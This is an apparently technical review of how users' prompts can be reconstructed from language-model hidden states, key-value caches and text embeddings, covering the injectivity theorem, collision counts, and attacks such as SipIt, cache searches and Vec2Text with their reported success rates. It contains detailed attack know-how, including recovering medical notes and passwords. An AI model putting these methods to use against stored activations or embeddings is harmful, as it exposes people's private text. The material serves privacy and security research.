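In phase retrieval, the number of measurements needed grows with the number of unknowns. For a finite set of inputs, a single number can be enough. For example, a + 10b identifies each pair of digits (a, b). Almost any other weight θ would work in place of 10, because two different pairs can share a value of a + θb only if θ is one of a finite list of fractions. But if θ is very close to one of those fractions, rounding can make two outputs equal. With θ = 1/3 + 10⁻⁶, the pair (0, 3) gives 1.000003 and (1, 0) gives 1, which are equal when rounded to five decimals.

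The theorem has the same limitation. Finitely many different hidden states always have a positive separation margin, but the theorem doesn't bound it from below. A volume argument shows that no useful lower bound can hold for all prompts. Balls centered on the hidden states, each with a radius of half the margin, don't overlap, so only a limited number fit into a given space. If N hidden states are d-dimensional vectors of length at most R, their margin is at most 2R/(N^(1/d) − 1).

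GPT-2 Small has hidden states of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum prompt length of 1,024 tokens, so its margin over all prompts is at most about a millionth of R. Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a maximum prompt length of 131,072 tokens, so its margin is below 10⁻¹⁶² times R. These upper bounds on the margin hold even in exact arithmetic.

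### Searching for collisions

A much smaller set of prompts can have a far larger margin. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of web and other text, and Python code. They compared the last-token hidden states of all pairs, about 5 billion for each model, and found no collisions. To allow for rounding, they counted two vectors as a collision if every coordinate agreed to within about one part in 100,000.

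| Model | Smallest distance, first layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 or 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.136 to 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 8.780 or 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The paper gives more than one final-layer value for three of these models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the value is 0.620 in the main search but 1.274 in both the comparison with quantized models and the discussion of the closest pairs. Every value is far above zero, so the conclusion still holds, but anyone who needs to know how much noise the model tolerates should use the smaller value or measure it again.

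The closest pairs were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. Averaging in attention may explain this, since another copy of a token already present changes an average very little. A search of unrelated texts would miss such pairs.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions where they seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting hidden states in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google. Again they found no collisions. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. If they compared only continuations of the same prompt, that figure is right for Gemma, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives only about 12.6 billion pairs.

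Prompts that lead to the same prediction also had distinct hidden states. One test put each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The smallest distance between two final-layer hidden states was 3.5 for Mistral-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-2 Small accepts about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different prompts, so 100,000 are a vanishingly small sample.

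### Margins by layer and by length

The distances in the table grow with depth, but so does the length of the hidden states. Von Strauss therefore divided the distances by the average length in the same layer. The tests used up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts, and models from the Llama and Qwen families with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

For each prompt, von Strauss measured the distance to the nearest other hidden state, then took the 1st percentile of these distances. This estimate is less sensitive to outliers than the true margin, but it is larger, so it doesn't guarantee that the closest pairs are separated. The estimate grew with depth, but it stayed roughly constant across layers when divided by the average length of the hidden states, so much of the apparent gain in separation came from the hidden states getting longer. The estimate also changed little as the prompts grew from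 16 to 512 tokens. Llama models had larger values than Qwen models, while models within each family were similar.

Scale still matters when the noise has a fixed size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pairs of hidden states closer than 0.01 occurred only in the early layers, so noise of that size is most likely to make two prompts hard to tell apart there.

Von Strauss also estimated a lower Lipschitz bound by dividing the distance between two hidden states by the number of positions at which the prompts have different tokens, again taking the lowest 1 percent, this time from 50,000 random pairs per layer. The estimate fell as prompts became longer, which von Strauss interprets as a sign that longer contexts bring the hidden states of difficult pairs closer together. Part of the fall comes from dividing by the number of differing positions, because two unrelated texts differ at almost every position.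 If their hidden states stay 1 apart, the ratio is about 1/16 for 16 tokens and 1/512 for 512. Testing random pairs also provides little information about prompts that differ in a single token, which are usually the hardest to tell apart.

Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to see whether training brings different prompts closer to sharing a hidden state. The scaled margin estimate stayed at about 0.2 and the scaled Lipschitz estimate at about 0.002, with no steady rise or fall.

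### Rounded weights and rounded activations

Nikolaou and colleagues compared 32-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of three models and found that rounding the weights caused no collisions. They write that rounding more than doubled the smallest distances between hidden states, but in their figures the increase ranged from 1.5-fold for 4-bit Mistral-7B to 5.2-fold for 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report how much the hidden states themselves grew, so the larger distances don't show that the rounded models separate prompts better.

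To round the activations instead, von Strauss stored the hidden states of an unrounded model and then rounded each coordinate to b bits, meaning one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, with the same spacing throughout a layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,713 pairs collided at 4 bits but not at 8, mostly in the deeper layers.

The rounding was crude because the largest coordinate in a layer determined the spacing between levels. If that coordinate is 30, the levels at 4 bits are 4 apart, and every coordinate between −2 and 2 becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that using a separate scale for each coordinate, or ignoring a few extreme values, could reduce this loss of detail. The number of collisions therefore depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits.

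Von Strauss also proved that rounding never creates a collision if the spacing is below the margin divided by √d, because each hidden state then moves by less than half the margin. A larger spacing can also avoid collisions, since rounding errors seldom all push two states towards each other.

### Counting the possible hidden states

Computers store finitely many digits, so a hidden state can take only finitely many values. The last hidden state of GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 12,288 bits, or at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ different states. Choosing one of 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, so there are more prompts of 787 tokens than possible states. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens, so some prompts must share a hidden state. With 32-bit numbers, this counting argument no longer proves that GPT-2 Small has such collisions, but it still does for models with longer contexts.

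| Model | Bits per number | Longest prompts that could all have different states | Longest prompt accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 | 786 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| GPT-2 Small | 32 | 1,573 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 3,862 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 7,724 tokens | 131,072 tokens |

These lengths are upper limits. A trained model uses only some of the available bit patterns, so collisions may start with shorter prompts.

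The theorem remains true because it concerns real numbers, and a hidden state made of real numbers has infinitely many possible values. But the weights a computer can store also form a finite set, and every finite set has measure zero. Because the theorem can fail on a set of measure zero, it guarantees nothing about any particular stored model. Von Strauss says that training in finite precision falls outside the theorem.

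The count doesn't show which prompts collide, and most long token sequences are gibberish. If each token of ordinary text is a choice among 32 likely continuations, or 5 bits, there are about 2⁵¹²⁰ ordinary texts of 1,024 tokens, far fewer than the 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible states of GPT-2 Small. Ordinary texts could therefore all have different states even though some prompts must collide. This is consistent with the searches finding no collisions, since a random sample has practically no chance of containing two prompts with the same state when there are so many possible states.

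Finite precision can also make positions indistinguishable. Some transformers encode positions with waves. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that such an encoding eventually repeats if the computer keeps a fixed number of decimals. With two decimals, a full turn of 2π is rounded to 6.28, so a wave that advances by 1 at each position returns to its start after 157 positions, or exactly 25 turns. With exact numbers it would never return, because π is irrational.

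### Vectors instead of tokens

The theorem doesn't apply when a transformer receives vectors that don't correspond to tokens, such as images converted to vectors or a "soft prompt" of vectors that developers tune to steer the model. Two input vectors of 768 numbers each contain 1,536 real numbers, while the last hidden state has only 768, and a continuous map to a lower-dimensional space must send some different inputs to the same output.

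Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied the opposite property, *surjectivity*, which means that every possible output comes from at least one input. They proved that GPT-style transformers are surjective when their inputs are arbitrary vectors. Each part of a block in these models computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN is layer normalization and f is either attention or a feed-forward network. To produce a given output y, x must equal y − f(LN(x)). Layer normalization has bounded output, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too, and y − f(LN(x)) always lies in some ball around y. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball to itself sends at least one point to itself. Applied to the map from x to y − f(LN(x)), the theorem gives the required x.

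The sum with x is essential for surjectivity. Jiang and Haghtalab show that neither softmax attention nor a two-layer network with ReLU or GELU is reliably surjective by itself. Surjectivity also doesn't imply injectivity. For example, t + 5 sin t takes every real value, but it is zero at t = 0 and near t = 4.1 and t = 4.9.

Every hidden state that a text prompt produces therefore also comes from infinitely many sequences of vectors. If we fix the final state at the last position and choose any states at the earlier positions, some sequence of input vectors will produce them all. Someone who finds vectors that reproduce a stored hidden state may not have found the prompt.

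Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that for any output, even a harmful one, there is in principle an input that elicits it, though they add that this input may be infeasible to find. The input also need not correspond to any text, since finitely many prompts can reach only finitely many hidden states.

### Checking a particular model

1. Check the architecture. Look for ReLU, rotary positions without a start token, and tokens with identical embedding vectors. Inputs that aren't tokens need a separate argument.
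2. Multiply the width of the hidden state by the bits per number, and divide by the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. If the longest allowed prompt exceeds the result, some prompts collide.
3. Measure the smallest distance between hidden states for the prompts that matter, at the layer and precision in use. Include pairs that differ in one token, in a trailing line break or in the number of repetitions of a token.
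4. Compare half of that distance with the largest error that storage or added noise can cause.

Suppose a company stores final-layer hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B for 100,000 documents, and the smallest distance between any two is 0.62. Rounding each of the 4,096 coordinates to the nearest multiple of δ moves a state by at most 32δ. If δ is below about 0.0097, this is less than half the smallest distance, so each rounded state is still closest to its own document's original state. If the smallest distance were 0.001, as for first-layer states, δ would have to be below about 0.000016. Larger values of δ don't necessarily cause collisions, but the company would have to test for them. The result covers only these 100,000 documents, and a new document's state could be closer to one of theirs than any two are now.

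## Recovering a prompt from the hidden states at every position

In split inference, the user's device runs the first few blocks of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. The server needs the states at all positions because later blocks attend to every position. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server's operator also has the model's weights and follows the protocol, but wants to know what the user typed. Someone who obtains a leaked cache of a model's intermediate results is in a similar position.

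An attacker who has the hidden state at every position can recover the prompt one token at a time instead of searching over whole prompts. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the first state depends only on the first token. The attacker can run the model on every one-token prompt and find the one that reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, the second state depends on only one unknown token, which the attacker can find the same way, and so on to the end of the prompt.

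### SipIt on a three-word vocabulary

Nikolaou and colleagues call their version of this procedure SipIt. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three words, "dogs", "chase" and "cats", numbered 1, 2 and 4. The hidden state at each position is the word's own number plus half the average of the earlier words' numbers. The prompt "cats chase dogs" then has the states 4, 4 and 2.5, and SipIt recovers the prompt from them as follows.

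1. The one-word prompts "dogs", "chase" and "cats" give 1, 2 and 4. The first state is 4, so the first word is "cats".
2. After "cats", the three words give 3, 4 and 6. The second state is 4, so the second word is "chase".
3. After "cats chase", they give 2.5, 3.5 and 5.5. The third state is 2.5, so the third word is "dogs".

The first two states are equal although the words differ. This doesn't prevent recovery, because SipIt compares only continuations of the same known prefix at each step. It therefore requires that different next tokens after the same prefix give different states, which is a weaker condition than the injectivity theorem provides.

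The example takes at most 9 checks, compared with 27 possible three-word prompts. In general, the number of checks is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, that is 20 × 50,257, or about one million checks, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

SipIt usually needs far fewer checks because it uses gradients to choose which token to try next. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token and changes that vector to bring the model's state closer to the observed one. After each change, it tests the token whose embedding is nearest to the vector and rules that token out if the state doesn't match.

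SipIt's running time grows faster than the prompt's length, although Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as linear. Only the number of checks grows in proportion to the length. Each check runs the model on the prefix recovered so far, which gets longer with each token. Fan and colleagues calculate that the total work in attention grows with the cube of the length, so a prompt ten times as long takes about 1,000 times as much work. Saving the intermediate results for the prefix reduces this to about 100 times, because each check then processes only the new token. Each check also takes more computation in larger models and at deeper layers.

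Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SipIt still recovers the prompt from inexact states if the error at every position is less than half the local separation margin there. This margin is the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens would produce after the same prefix. In the toy model, the margin after "cats chase" is 1, so the error must be less than 0.5. An observed state of 2.9 is still closest to 2.5, the state for "dogs", but 3.1 is closer to the state for "chase".

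### Tests of the search

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 100 GPT-2 Small prompts of 20 tokens, 90 percent of them meaningful sentences and the rest random tokens. It recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered them all but took 3,890 seconds, and an older gradient method, HardPrompts, recovered none. SipIt also recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 112 seconds on Mistral and 549 on Llama. It tried about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per token.

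The 4-bit runs are a test of noise, as Nikolaou and colleagues present them, only if the attacker computes the candidate states with different weights. An attacker who runs the same rounded model has nothing to correct for. The samples are also small and the prompts short. A method that fails on 3 percent of prompts would still recover 100 out of 100 about 5 percent of the time. In another test, with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

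Several months earlier, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) had published a larger test in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (the conference version is called *Hidden No More*). They recovered prompts one token at a time without using gradients. They used a language model to rank the possible next tokens by probability and tested the most likely first. This cut the average number of checks per token to about 100, and the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

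Exact matching fails in practice because graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept the first token whose state is within a set distance of the observed one. They tuned that distance on 50 prompts and tested the method on 1,000 others of up to 50 tokens, at six layers from the 1st to the 26th. For Gemma-2-2B, the method recovered every prompt exactly at all six layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9 percent of prompts at layer 21, and 99.7 percent at layer 26.

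The few errors mostly involved line breaks, hyphens and accidentally repeated words, such as "the price price was high". The ranking put a wrong token ahead of the right one, and the program accepted it because its state was close enough. Comparing all tokens before choosing would avoid such errors but take much longer. The method stops at the first acceptable token, so Nikolaou and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it has to compare them all.

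A prompt can be recovered even when its hidden states have been shuffled. Some privacy schemes shuffle the positions, the numbers within each state, or both. Thomas and colleagues handle shuffled positions by comparing each candidate with all the states not yet matched, and shuffled numbers by sorting both vectors before comparing them. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered at least 99.0 percent of prompts exactly for Gemma and 97.6 percent for Llama.

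### Gradients without a search at every step

In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments, the adjustable vector moves freely and the program chooses a token only at the end. At each position, the program tests the tokens nearest to the final vector and keeps the first that reproduces the observed last-layer state. If none does, it keeps the nearest token. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and prompts of at most ten tokens.

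| Gradient steps | Tokens tested, at most | Text | Prompts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10% |
| 600 | 100 | Web pages | 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | Web pages | 450 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Web pages | 200 | 97.5% |

Much of the improvement comes from testing more tokens, because the right one was usually near the top of the list even when the program picked the wrong one. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most accurate gradient setting recovered 96 at 30.6 seconds per token.

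The most frequent errors involved "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embedding vectors of such common words lie close together, so a slight error leads to a neighbouring word. They conclude that names, numbers and technical terms are easier to recover, which would be bad for privacy. But common words appear so often that they would top a list of errors even if all tokens were equally hard to recover. The 542 errors they analysed also came from only about 150 failed prompts, so many probably followed from an earlier mistake in the same prompt.

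An attacker can detect a failed recovery without knowing the prompt. If SipIt had chosen "dogs" instead of "chase" in the toy example, the second state would have been 3 instead of 4. The candidates at the third position would then have given 2.25, 3.25 and 5.25, none of which equals 2.5. Słowikowski and Majewski summed the squared mismatches over all positions. The total stayed near 10⁻¹¹ for exact recoveries and was about ten billion times larger for failed ones. An attacker could go back to the position where the mismatch first jumps and try the whole vocabulary there.

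Fan and colleagues adjust the vectors for all positions at once, then replace each with the token whose embedding vector is nearest. They tested this method, ActInv, on models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, split after the fifth block. On Qwen3-30B, it recovered 99.5 percent of the tokens in medical dialogues averaging 112 tokens. It missed an average of 0.6 tokens per dialogue, so a recovered dialogue could easily contain an error. On Qwen3-8B, ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt and SipIt took 4.92, with about the same accuracy. SipIt was so slow that Fan and colleagues cut the prompts for this comparison to a tenth of their length, about four tokens on average.

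The injectivity theorem's exact-recovery guarantee doesn't extend to ActInv, although they argue that it does. This is because ActInv searches among arbitrary vectors, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Deeper layers

Gradient methods recover less of the prompt from deeper layers. With half the numbers in each state set to zero, Fan and colleagues recovered 98.9 percent of the tokens in general questions when they split Qwen3-0.6B at the second block, but 69.8 percent when they split it at the seventh. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, found that in deep layers the gradients become very large and the optimization stops at wrong answers. They limited the gradients by building each vector from a fixed set of basis vectors with bounded weights. Of 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, this method exactly recovered 48 percent from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B,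 27 percent from layer 24 and 4 percent from layer 32, the last layer.

Deep states may still contain the prompt even though these recovery rates fall. At layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, which also has 32 layers, Thomas and colleagues' search still recovered 99.7 percent of prompts. The models and texts differ, but the contrast suggests that the optimization fails many layers before the prompt information is lost.

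Dong and colleagues recovered long prompts well, but none without errors. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token-matching score of 86.9 out of 100. In the recovered long prompts, tokens from other languages often replaced English words.

### Key-value caches

When a language model writes a reply, it caches two vectors for each token at every layer, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Attention uses the keys to compute a weight for each position, then takes the weighted average of the values. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) points out that services usually store these caches unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes would slow down the replies.

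Keys and values are linear functions of the vector that enters the attention layer. If the matrix that produces them is square and invertible, an attacker can use its inverse to recover that vector. In the first layer, this is the token's own vector, which let Luo and colleagues recover prompts almost perfectly from LLaMA-7B. An attacker who inverts a deeper layer gets only another hidden state. Most newer models also produce keys and values with fewer numbers than the input, so the matrix has no inverse. The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B for this reason, though it worked on the first layer of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

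Searching token by token avoids both problems, and the cache of any single layer is enough. Luo and colleagues try likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and accept a token if its distance from the stored cache is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. This rule wrongly accepts about 0.13 percent of other tokens. If the right token is the 64th tried, the search has a 92 percent chance of reaching it without accepting a wrong one first, but only an 18 percent chance of getting 20 such tokens right in a row.

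An attacker who can first run known texts through the model can measure typical distances and set a better threshold. In a test on 1,000 real conversations, text recovered with a threshold set this way was nearly identical to the original at the first, middle and last layers of all five models whose exact weights the attacker had.

Luo and colleagues also tried a method without a search. They loaded a stolen cache into the model, added the instruction "Repeat the previous content", and let the model continue. This method requires the cache of every layer and usually produces an approximate copy of the prompt. Its word-overlap score averaged 0.42 out of 1.

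Some attacks don't need the cache's contents. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that an attack called PromptPeek lets an ordinary user of a shared service reconstruct other people's prompts. The attacker guesses how a stored prompt starts, and the order in which the service answers requests reveals whether the guess matched. Luo and colleagues object that many services store caches in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once.

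### Without the exact weights

An attacker can sometimes use the weights of a related model instead of the target's own. Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B using only the public base model. Text recovered from the first layer scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original prompt, but text from the middle layer never scored above 0.5. When they used LLaMA-7B to attack Llama-2-7B, which has nearly the same design but was trained separately, the score stayed below 0.1.

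An attacker without suitable weights can still train a decoder on pairs of texts and hidden states, provided they can obtain such pairs from the target model. Dong and colleagues reached a token-matching score of 81.6 this way on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Even a very simple decoder can recover a lot from an early layer. In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026), a decoder trained on fewer than 1,000 tokens identified about 59 percent of tokens from the hidden states after two layers. With only 221 test tokens, however, the result varied by about 10 points between runs.

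Approximate recoveries often reveal the prompt's content. For example, a reconstruction in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) contains "It was directs by British film maker", with "directs" in place of the original "directed".

| Method | What the attacker needs | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Weights; one layer, all positions | No token matches closely enough |
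| Search in order of probability (Thomas and colleagues) | Weights; one layer, all positions in any order | A likely but wrong token passes the threshold |
| Gradients, one position at a time (Słowikowski and Majewski) | Weights; last layer, all positions | The mismatch jumps at the first wrong token |
| Gradients, all positions at once (Fan and colleagues) | Weights up to the split; all positions there | Stray tokens among correct ones |
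| Gradients with basis vectors (Dong and colleagues) | Weights of the model or a close relative; one layer, all positions | Words from other languages |
| Cache search (Luo and colleagues) | Weights of the model or a close relative; one layer's cache | A wrong token early on, or nonsense if the weights are unrelated |

### When only the last state is available

Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient, exact recovery of a prompt from its last hidden state alone to future work. As of early December 2026, no published method appears to have achieved it for ordinary prompts. The last state depends on all the tokens, so an attacker can't confirm the first token before guessing the rest. Trying every possibility for 20 GPT-2 tokens would take about 10⁹⁴ checks, compared with about one million when the states at every position are available.

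Trained decoders recover part of the text. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to convert a last-token state into inputs for a second language model, which writes out the text. This recovered about half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages, with word-overlap scores from 0.46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.64 for Gemma-7B. Longer passages lost more of their wording but kept much of their meaning. Badger's low scores on 512-token texts fit this pattern.

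More recent work has mostly not aimed to recover the exact text. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that reconstructs the meaning of a prompt from a single state. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates texts whose activations point in nearly the same direction as the target, so a different text with a similar activation counts as a success.

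The last hidden state can still reveal a prompt if the attacker already knows most of it. Suppose an app inserts a patient's date of birth into a fixed form and stores only the last hidden state. A century has about 36,500 dates, so an attacker who knows the form and has the weights can run the model on every one. That takes fewer checks than SipIt needs in the worst case to recover a single GPT-2 token.

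## Recovering text from a single embedding or output distribution

Text is harder to recover from an embedding than from the hidden states at every position. An embedding, like the last hidden state alone, combines the whole text into one vector, so an attacker can't check one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens, far too many to try.

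An embedding has more than enough room to encode a short text. GTR-base, a public embedding model for text search, outputs 768 numbers of 32 bits each, or 24,576 bits, while 32 tokens take only about 480 bits. The difficulty is finding the text that produced a given embedding. Training makes this search easier because it places texts with similar meanings close together. A partly correct guess therefore tends to have an embedding near the target, and an attacker can look for changes that bring it nearer.

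The injectivity theorem for language models doesn't cover GTR-base, because GTR-base uses bidirectional attention. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that exact collisions are rare enough to ignore. The paper's experiments showed no sign of collisions, although earlier researchers had constructed texts with similar embeddings but no words in common.

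Systems that search documents by meaning split each document into passages, store an embedding of each passage, and return the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Many chatbots use this kind of search to add relevant documents to a prompt. Some companies send only the embeddings to an outside database service and keep the text themselves. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, point out that if an organization keeps only embeddings to comply with a policy of storing less data, it may still be keeping recoverable text.

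### How Vec2Text works

Morris and colleagues' inversion attack, Vec2Text, improves a guess by repeatedly comparing its embedding with the target.

1. A first model reads the target embedding and writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model to get its embedding.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess.
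4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the original experiments.

A more thorough version keeps several guesses in each round, generates several corrections of each, and continues with the corrections whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Both models start from T5-base, a general model that turns one text into another. To train them, the attacker needs a large collection of texts with their embeddings. Morris and colleagues used 5 million Wikipedia passages for GTR-base. They calculated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each through OpenAI's service would have cost $35 in 2023. The corrector trains on only one round of correction, starting from the first model's guesses, but it also improves its own guesses in later rounds.

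Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right for 32-token Wikipedia passages, but with 50 rounds of correction and the more thorough search, it recovered 92 percent of them exactly. Most of the gain came from computing the embedding of each new guess. In a test without the thorough search, the corrector recovered 52.0 percent exactly, while a version without access to the guess's embedding recovered 4.2 percent. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, Vec2Text recovered 50.0 percent starting from random tokens and 51.6 percent starting from the first model's guess.

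### Reading the scores

Researchers measure success in several ways. *Exact match* is the percentage of texts that the attack reproduces perfectly. *Token F1* combines the share of guessed tokens that are in the original with the share of original tokens that are in the guess, ignoring order. *BLEU* compares runs of one to four words, so it rewards correct order. *ROUGE-L* uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. *Cosine similarity* compares the two texts' embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

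None of these scores measures factual accuracy. Suppose the original is a medical note that reads "patient takes 5 mg of warfarin daily". If we treat each word as a token, two possible reconstructions score as follows.

| Score out of 100 | "patient takes 50 mg of warfarin daily" | "warfarin 5 mg each day for patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 86 | 57 |
| ROUGE-L | 86 | 29 |
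| BLEU | 49 | 0 |

The reconstruction with ten times the correct dose scores higher on every measure except exact match, where both get zero.

A recovered text can contain the same kind of mistake even when its embedding has high cosine similarity to the original's. In an example from Morris and colleagues, the original text says a German painter was born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. Vec2Text's second guess gave 18 August and "Egeland", yet its similarity to the original was 0.99. The third guess, which lacked only a comma, also had a similarity of 0.99. A similarity of exactly 1 is much stronger evidence, and it confirms the recovery if no other plausible text has the same embedding. An attacker who can query the embedding model can check the similarity without knowing the original text.

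Exact-match rates can also understate what an attacker learns. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens. The patients' real names had been removed, and other researchers had inserted invented ones. Vec2Text recovered 26 percent of the notes exactly, but 89 percent of the full names. It did worse on specific medical terms, such as "hypoxic".

### What the reproducibility study confirmed

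In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments using the trained models that Morris and colleagues released. This tests whether those models perform as reported, but not whether others could train equally good ones.

| Embedding model | Text | Exact match, original | Exact match, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% | 94.0% |
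| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, 32 tokens | 60.9% | Not tested, model unreleased |
| OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Exact match varied more without the thorough search. For GTR-base it was 59.1 percent, compared with 40.6 percent in the original, although BLEU was about 85 in both. Small differences in many texts can change exact match a lot while barely affecting BLEU.

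Seputis and colleagues didn't have the original 32-token model for ada-002, so they used the one trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. It recovered only 4.8 percent of the 32-token web passages. They conclude that Vec2Text works best on texts as long as those it was trained on. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model reached a BLEU score of 95 on Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens. The questions were complete, whereas the web passages had been cut off at 32 tokens, and the model may have seen few such fragments in training.

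Seputis and colleagues often got worse results on unfamiliar kinds of text than Morris and colleagues had reported. On biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, for example, they got a BLEU score of 8.6 instead of 22.8. They suspect that the original experiments used several versions of the model, and they found that some of those experiments used as few as 90 texts.

They also tried to recover 1,000 leaked passwords at each of three strengths. Vec2Text recovered 36 percent of the easy passwords, 22 percent of the medium ones and 4 percent of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings. The hard group included both random-looking strings and passwords that contain ordinary words, such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", so the 4 percent doesn't show that Vec2Text can recover random strings.

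### Attacks that need less data or access

An attacker with only a few leaked texts and their embeddings can't train Vec2Text well. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) instead use 150,000 public texts to train a decoder for their own embedding model. They then use the leaked pairs to find a linear map from the victim's embeddings to their own.

In two dimensions, two pairs are enough to find the map. Suppose the victim's embeddings of two leaked texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's embeddings of the same texts are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The map is then a quarter turn, which takes a stolen vector (0.6, 0.8) to (−0.8, 0.6). The attacker's decoder turns the result into text. With more pairs than dimensions, ALGEN chooses the map with the smallest total squared error. With fewer pairs, the map discards any part of a stolen vector that lies outside the space spanned by the leaked ones.

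One leaked pair gave a ROUGE-L score of about 10, barely above the 7 for random vectors. With 1,000 pairs, the score was about 41 for two OpenAI embedding models, while Vec2Text trained on as many pairs stayed below 20 on the models tested. Much of the remaining error came from the decoder, which scored only 54 even on the attacker's own embeddings. Chen and colleagues also report cosine similarities above 0.9 for the OpenAI models, but these compare the mapped vector with the attacker's embedding of the original text, so they measure the quality of the map and don't involve the reconstructed text.

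An attacker who can query the embedding model doesn't need leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to build the text one token at a time. At each step, the language model proposes continuations, and the attacker embeds them with a local model. The attacker also sends some of them to the victim's model and uses the returned embeddings to fit a linear map between the two models' embeddings. The attacker then uses this map to estimate how close the other continuations are to the target embedding. The attack keeps continuations that are both close to the target and probable under the language model, and it sends fewer queries as the text grows.

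On 200 web passages embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 26 on ROUGE-L and ALGEN scored 14. Kim and colleagues gave the rival methods 1,000 training pairs from a different kind of text, which put them at a disadvantage. For text-embedding-3-large, ALGEN scored 15 in this test but 41 in Chen and colleagues' test, where the pairs and the targets came from the same dataset. This difference gives reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' claim that ALGEN transfers well between domains. Zero2Text's scores are also far from exact recovery, which Kim and colleagues don't report.

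The results also show why cosine similarities are hard to compare across embedding models. With so little training data, Vec2Text produced mostly wrong text for every model, matching about 13 percent of single words. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.12 for text-embedding-3-small but 0.52 for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

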